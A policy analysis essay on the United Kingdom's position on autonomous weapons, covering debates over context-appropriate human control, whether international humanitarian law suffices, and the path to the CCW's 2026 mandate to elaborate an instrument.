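UK Stop Killer Robots responded to the 2022 policy in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*. It welcomed the recognition that a line existed but objected that context-appropriate human involvement "could mean almost anything", which in its view left the public to trust the military to decide what was appropriate. It also criticised the policy for omitting the limits on time and area that the campaign had requested in 2020, and any mention of whether users understand what will trigger a weapon. The policy also did not indicate whether machines might automatically fire on people.

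Britain's allies use similar language. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, compares the British formula with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a NATO principle that also uses the word "appropriate". All three leave the amount of human control unspecified.

There is good reason to leave some of it open. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticised attempts to impose a uniform protocol on every weapon, from defences against rockets to systems that hunt for targets among civilians. They argued that milder forms of control may be enough for certain defensive weapons and for others used in very limited environments. The warship example supports their argument, because requiring a person to approve each shot would leave the crew defenceless, but applying a rule loose enough for the ship to a weapon over the town would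 be reckless.

But a rule can take account of context and still be definite. Minor (2023), in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, gave the Lords committee a dozen specific questions that Article 36 had first published in 2019. She asked, for example, whether it is reasonable to say that a weapon that will target both certain civilian and certain military objects should not operate where the two are mixed. A government that said yes would permit the ship's defences over empty sea and forbid, over a town, a munition that confuses buses with tanks, without setting one level of control for both. She also asked whether the human legal judgement must be made close enough in time to the strike to remain relevant.

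JSP 936 has since partly answered this. It requires bounds on a system's behaviour, mainly to make the risks easier to measure, but does not require commanders to set them again for each attack. Minor had asked about weapons whose target profiles come from machine learning, so that users do not know which physical features will trigger them. The ministry accepts that individual decisions by such software may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It also allows systems to keep learning in service if teams plan how to control and assure the changes. British statements since 2022 do not specifically address whether a weapon may identify people as targets by their biometric features.

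In 2022, critics could fairly say that "context-appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything. That criticism is less fair now, because a British official must identify the human role, justify it for each setting and get approval at a level that matches the risk. Outsiders still cannot tell from the published texts whether a particular attack, such as the five-minute search of one street, would meet these requirements.

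The CCW's expert group has tried to combine the two approaches. By May 2025 it was discussing "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and whether such control had to be direct, as Human Rights Watch (2025) told an online consultation. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted states to keep a paragraph on human control and judgement in the draft before the group in September 2026. The paragraph lists components of control, including a responsible chain of command and restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements.

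## The case against a new treaty and the UK's position in 2026

A draft paragraph on human control is not binding until governments decide what kind of text it will be part of. For most of the period since 2020, Britain argued that this text should not be a treaty.

### British views on the outcome in 2020

Early in 2020 Moyes found that Britain rejected a legal response but saw possible merit in a "code of conduct", and wanted more work on putting the Guiding Principles into practice. The commentary of 1 September was part of that work. It presented human control as the subject on which the talks could make progress, which leaves the form of that progress largely open.

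That autumn, critics quoted two more explicit phrases, which may not come from the commentary. In its November letter, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots disputed the British view that the existing framework was "more than sufficient" and objected to treating a "compendium of good practice" as the end point of the talks. The campaign cited the commentary elsewhere in the letter but gave no source for either phrase. Both are consistent with the ministry's reply of January 2021, which opposed a treaty and recommended exchanging good practice. British officials set out their full reasoning later, mainly in 2023 and 2024.

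### Whether existing law is enough

In *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, a 2023 statement to the GGE, the United Kingdom said it had long held that "there is no gap in the application of IHL" to autonomous weapons. The law governs how forces use a weapon and what effects it has, whatever its technology. An army that sends a loitering munition into a crowded market breaks the same rules as one that shells it. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the United Kingdom added that Additional Protocol I requires states to provide commanders with legal advisers, so lawyers remain involved once fighting starts. Israel, Russia and the United States also consider existing law adequate, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*.

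Treaty supporters agree that IHL applies but argue that it leaves too much undecided. In its reply to the government, UNA-UK said that states interpret the law differently. In May 2021 the ICRC, which has a special role in promoting the law of armed conflict, called for new binding rules because it feared a loss of human control and judgement in the use of force. It wanted to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, for example by type of target, duration and area. Breeze (2023) pointed out in evidence to the Lords inquiry that IHL does not cover police use of similar technology in peacetime.

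Breeze's point weakens the British case only slightly, because other law still applies to the police. The disagreement over interpretation is more serious. Britain is right that IHL applies to every weapon, but its rules can still leave the important question open. Two lawyers can apply the same rules and disagree about sending a munition over half a district for forty minutes. British officials had themselves treated the human role as unsettled a year earlier. The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022), a proposal for a manual on the law, listed "what degrees of control are necessary" among the questions for states to answer.

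The government also relies on weapons reviews to stop unlawful weapons from reaching the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence told the Lords committee in February 2024 that lawyers examine a system repeatedly as it develops, rather than approving it only once, and should do so again if an update materially changes it. The ministry accepted that systems that learn could pose particular difficulties and that its procedures would have to adapt.

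Austria's objection that national reviews build no common standard still applies to this part of the argument. Good British reviews are a reason to trust British weapons, but they do little to make other states' weapons trustworthy. British lawyers might forbid the munition's use in towns while lawyers elsewhere approve it, and neither group would have to explain its decision to the other. States outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, also have no treaty duty to conduct reviews, though a new CCW protocol could impose one.

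### Definitions and changing technology

No treaty on armed conflict defines an autonomous weapon, as HLS PILAC's *A compilation of materials apparently reflective of states' views* notes. British diplomats doubted that states could write a lasting definition. They told the GGE in 2023 that a "retroactive ban on technology as we understand it today" would not withstand rapid development.

Supporters of a ban had a precedent in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which China suggested as a model in September 2020. The UK answered that this protocol, like the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, bans a weapon because of its effect. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a missile, a gun or a minesweeper, not a type of weapon or an effect.

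Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty that would avoid the problem by regulating conduct. It would oblige states to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, so the drafters would not have to foresee every technology. The ICRC also describes autonomous weapons by what they do. Its description covers both the decades-old Harpy and a new drone guided by a neural network, and it would cover their successors.

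The argument that a treaty would become outdated works against a list of banned technologies, but has little force against a rule about what people must do. The UK's point about effects still has some force, because blinding is always the harm that the laser protocol exists to prevent, whereas an autonomous gun that shoots down a missile may harm nobody. A treaty would therefore have to permit some autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Most of the states that wanted new law in 2020 had already accepted this and asked for a combination of prohibitions and regulations.

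Britain has also shown that it can accept a definition. Article 36 (2023) pointed out that Britain and five other states had used, in a joint paper, the same definition that the Lords committee later proposed and the government refused. (Article 36 would drop the definition's reference to "lethal" force, since any weapon can cause death.) British officials evidently found the wording clear enough to use in Geneva. The government's main worry was what others might do with an official national definition.

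### Good practice compared with a treaty

The last part of the British argument concerns the speed of technological change. In 2023 several delegations said that measures to reduce risk and build confidence were no substitute for a legally binding instrument. In *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, the United Kingdom argued the reverse, that a binding instrument could not replace such measures. It said that complex technologies change quickly and that regulation has to suit the particular technology and the way people use it.

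This argument is persuasive for technical matters. Testers may learn that snow on a tractor makes the munition's software mistake it for a tank. They can add snow trials to a shared handbook within months, while amending a treaty could take years.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) nevertheless told the GGE that compendiums of best practice were "not the answer" and that it was too early to compile them. Chile and Pakistan argued at the same session that a binding instrument had advantages over voluntary texts. In their letter, however, the British campaigners accepted a compendium as a tool for discussing which additional rules were necessary, as long as governments did not stop there.

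That seems the better reply. A treaty could impose a few lasting duties, such as limiting the area and duration of each attack, and a handbook could explain how to fulfil them. The handbook alone would not be enough, because a government can ignore voluntary guidance without breaking any obligation. Britain has shown that good practice adapts faster than a treaty, but it has not shown that states must choose between the two.

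The campaigners also responded to the ministry's fear that a treaty would hamper useful technology. They said that, in their experience, many people in the technology and finance industries would welcome clearer law because it would protect their work from dangerous or unethical uses. They named no companies, so this is weak evidence about industry as a whole.

### What Britain offered instead

In August 2022, the UK proposed that the GGE commission a manual containing an "authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how IHL applies to LAWS, together with agreed best practice. The proposal was modelled on the Montreux Document on private military companies, the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on war at sea, which all explain existing law without binding states. The new manual would cover a weapon's life cycle under eight headings and identify characteristics that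 a weapon must or must not have to comply with the law. States could write it in voluntary sub-groups, and an independent panel of perhaps 15 to 20 experts could advise them.

Most of the outline consists of questions, such as what failure rate is acceptable in tests, whether machine learning requires a new legal review, and whether limits on a system's operation are needed and how commanders should set them.

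The United Kingdom's 2020 commentary is more assertive on the law. It states that distinguishing soldiers from civilians requires an ability to observe, recognise and "exercise situational judgement", and that deploying an autonomous system without regard to this is unlawful. Whoever decides on an attack must understand its context before anyone can assess whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The people who plan or decide upon the attack have a duty to take precautions, and they cannot pass this duty to a machine. A commander who sent the munition over a town with no recent information would struggle to meet these requirements. The passage gives her firmer guidance than the policy the Ministry of Defence had published two months earlier.

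One practical weakness of the plan was that the GGE would own the manual, so its members would have to agree on the text by consensus, as they would for a treaty. The UK expected some disagreements to remain and suggested that the manual could then collect the different methods states use, provided they were designed to comply with IHL. Such a manual might take years to write and still leave it unclear which of the two lawyers was right. Revising it would also need consensus, which removes much of the promised advantage in speed.

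Britain also put forward joint principles and good practices with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in 2022. In March 2023 the six countries proposed "Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems", which sounds like the title of a treaty. The Ministry of Defence later said the draft included articles on preventing weapons that "by their nature" cannot be used in accordance with IHL, and measures to ensure accountability.

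Such a text can contain prohibitions without creating new law. Three possible rules for the munition show how:

- *Forces may not use a munition that they cannot direct at a military target.* IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The rule applies an old prohibition to a new case.
- *Forces may not use a munition that selects people as targets.* This would be new, because IHL allows attacks on enemy soldiers and does not forbid every autonomous weapon that could carry them out.
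- *The munition may not search for more than thirty minutes without a fresh human check.* This would also be new. IHL might require an earlier check in a particular attack, but it sets no fixed period for all of them.

The joint articles followed the approach of the first rule. British diplomats said the articles provided clarity by examining IHL principles against the characteristics of these systems. That has some value, especially for a government with few military lawyers. But a government that rejected the articles would still have the same legal duties, and the articles contain no fixed limit on time or area.

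Whether a rule is new is separate from whether the document containing it is binding. States could put the first rule in a treaty and the third in a voluntary code. A country that denies that the law has gaps could therefore sign a binding instrument if it mostly restated what IHL already requires.

### The threat to defence interests

In December 2023, the Lords committee asked for swift agreement on an effective international instrument that would prohibit systems unable to comply with IHL. The government replied in February 2024 that IHL was already an effective framework and that the GGE was the right place "to advance negotiations on these issues".

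The ministry gave a more combative reason for rejecting the committee's definition. It said that people tend to use any official definition as the basis for a new legal ban, and called this "a threat to UK Defence interests" that came at the worst possible time given Russia's action in Ukraine. It argued that such a ban might cover systems that could act autonomously even if their users never allowed them to, and that adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain legitimate research elsewhere while pursuing unsafe uses themselves.

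A one-sided treaty is a real danger, since a ban restrains only the governments that obey it. The worry about unused capabilities is a good argument against a badly drafted ban, but a much weaker one against rules on how forces use a weapon. Some of Britain's allies have weighed these dangers differently. Article 36's *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* lists Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, all members of NATO, among the supporters of a binding instrument, along with New Zealand, a close intelligence partner. Their support shows that NATO members can back a treaty, though it does not prove that one would be safe for Britain.

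Russia has resisted new rules rather than promoting them to trap other countries, which makes Britain's conditions for any agreement hard to meet. In 2024 the government wrote that all countries developing lethal autonomous weapons, or likely to, would need to take part in negotiating the rules, and it called the CCW's consensus rule "crucial". These conditions protect Britain from being bound by rules that Russia has not accepted, but they also give Russia a veto over rules for everyone else.

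### The steps towards negotiation

Despite its objections to a treaty, Britain supported diplomatic steps that did not commit it to new law. In November 2023 it joined the consensus on a new GGE mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The following month it voted for General Assembly Resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

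Sir Keir Starmer, who became prime minister in July 2024, seemed to signal a change that September. Article 36 reports that he told the UN General Assembly that AI was "being deployed for military use without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would lead again on arms control. This seemed to conflict with the official position that the law had no gap, although he may have wanted agreement on how to apply existing rules rather than new ones.

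The GGE, under its Dutch chair, had meanwhile begun revising a "rolling text" of possible elements from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states, not including Britain, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and that they were ready to begin. Article 36 thought it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would block negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

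Britain explained its view in a working paper that November, after an annual CCW meeting that dealt only with administration and procedure. The United Kingdom (2025) praised a "significant step change" in the discussions and called the rolling text the group's best opportunity to fulfil its mandate. But it wanted to use the text as the basis for "further discussions and deliberations", especially on how to characterise the weapons and apply IHL, whereas the 42 states had said "negotiations". The paper did not say what legal form the result should take or repeat the claim that IHL had no gap, though its section on LAWS was only a paragraph long.

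Support for negotiations grew quickly over the next ten months. By 4 September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states had endorsed the GGE's text as a basis for negotiations. They included 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of the convention's parties. Automated Decision Research also counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in general. On 25 August the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had jointly called the GGE's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

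The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Britain, France and Germany were reportedly among the states that supported negotiations without first settling the legal status of the result. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

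The parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate". The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch found it disappointing. The new mandate still goes further than the 2023 one, which covered only the elements of an instrument.

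In a year, Britain went from supporting further deliberations to reportedly supporting negotiations, a stronger term than the conference adopted. Its reported position does not commit it to a binding result or concede that IHL has a gap. Leaving open whether the result would be binding was a concession for Germany, which already supported a binding instrument, but Britain could accept this without giving up its legal argument.

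The substance of the new talks may also suit Britain's approach. Thoeni told AFP that the talks should determine which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can permit but regulate. The joint draft articles of 2023 began from much the same distinction. Governments that want fixed limits on time, area or human targets will have to persuade the others to add them, and every party keeps its veto. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Britain would have to drop its insistence on consensus to join one.
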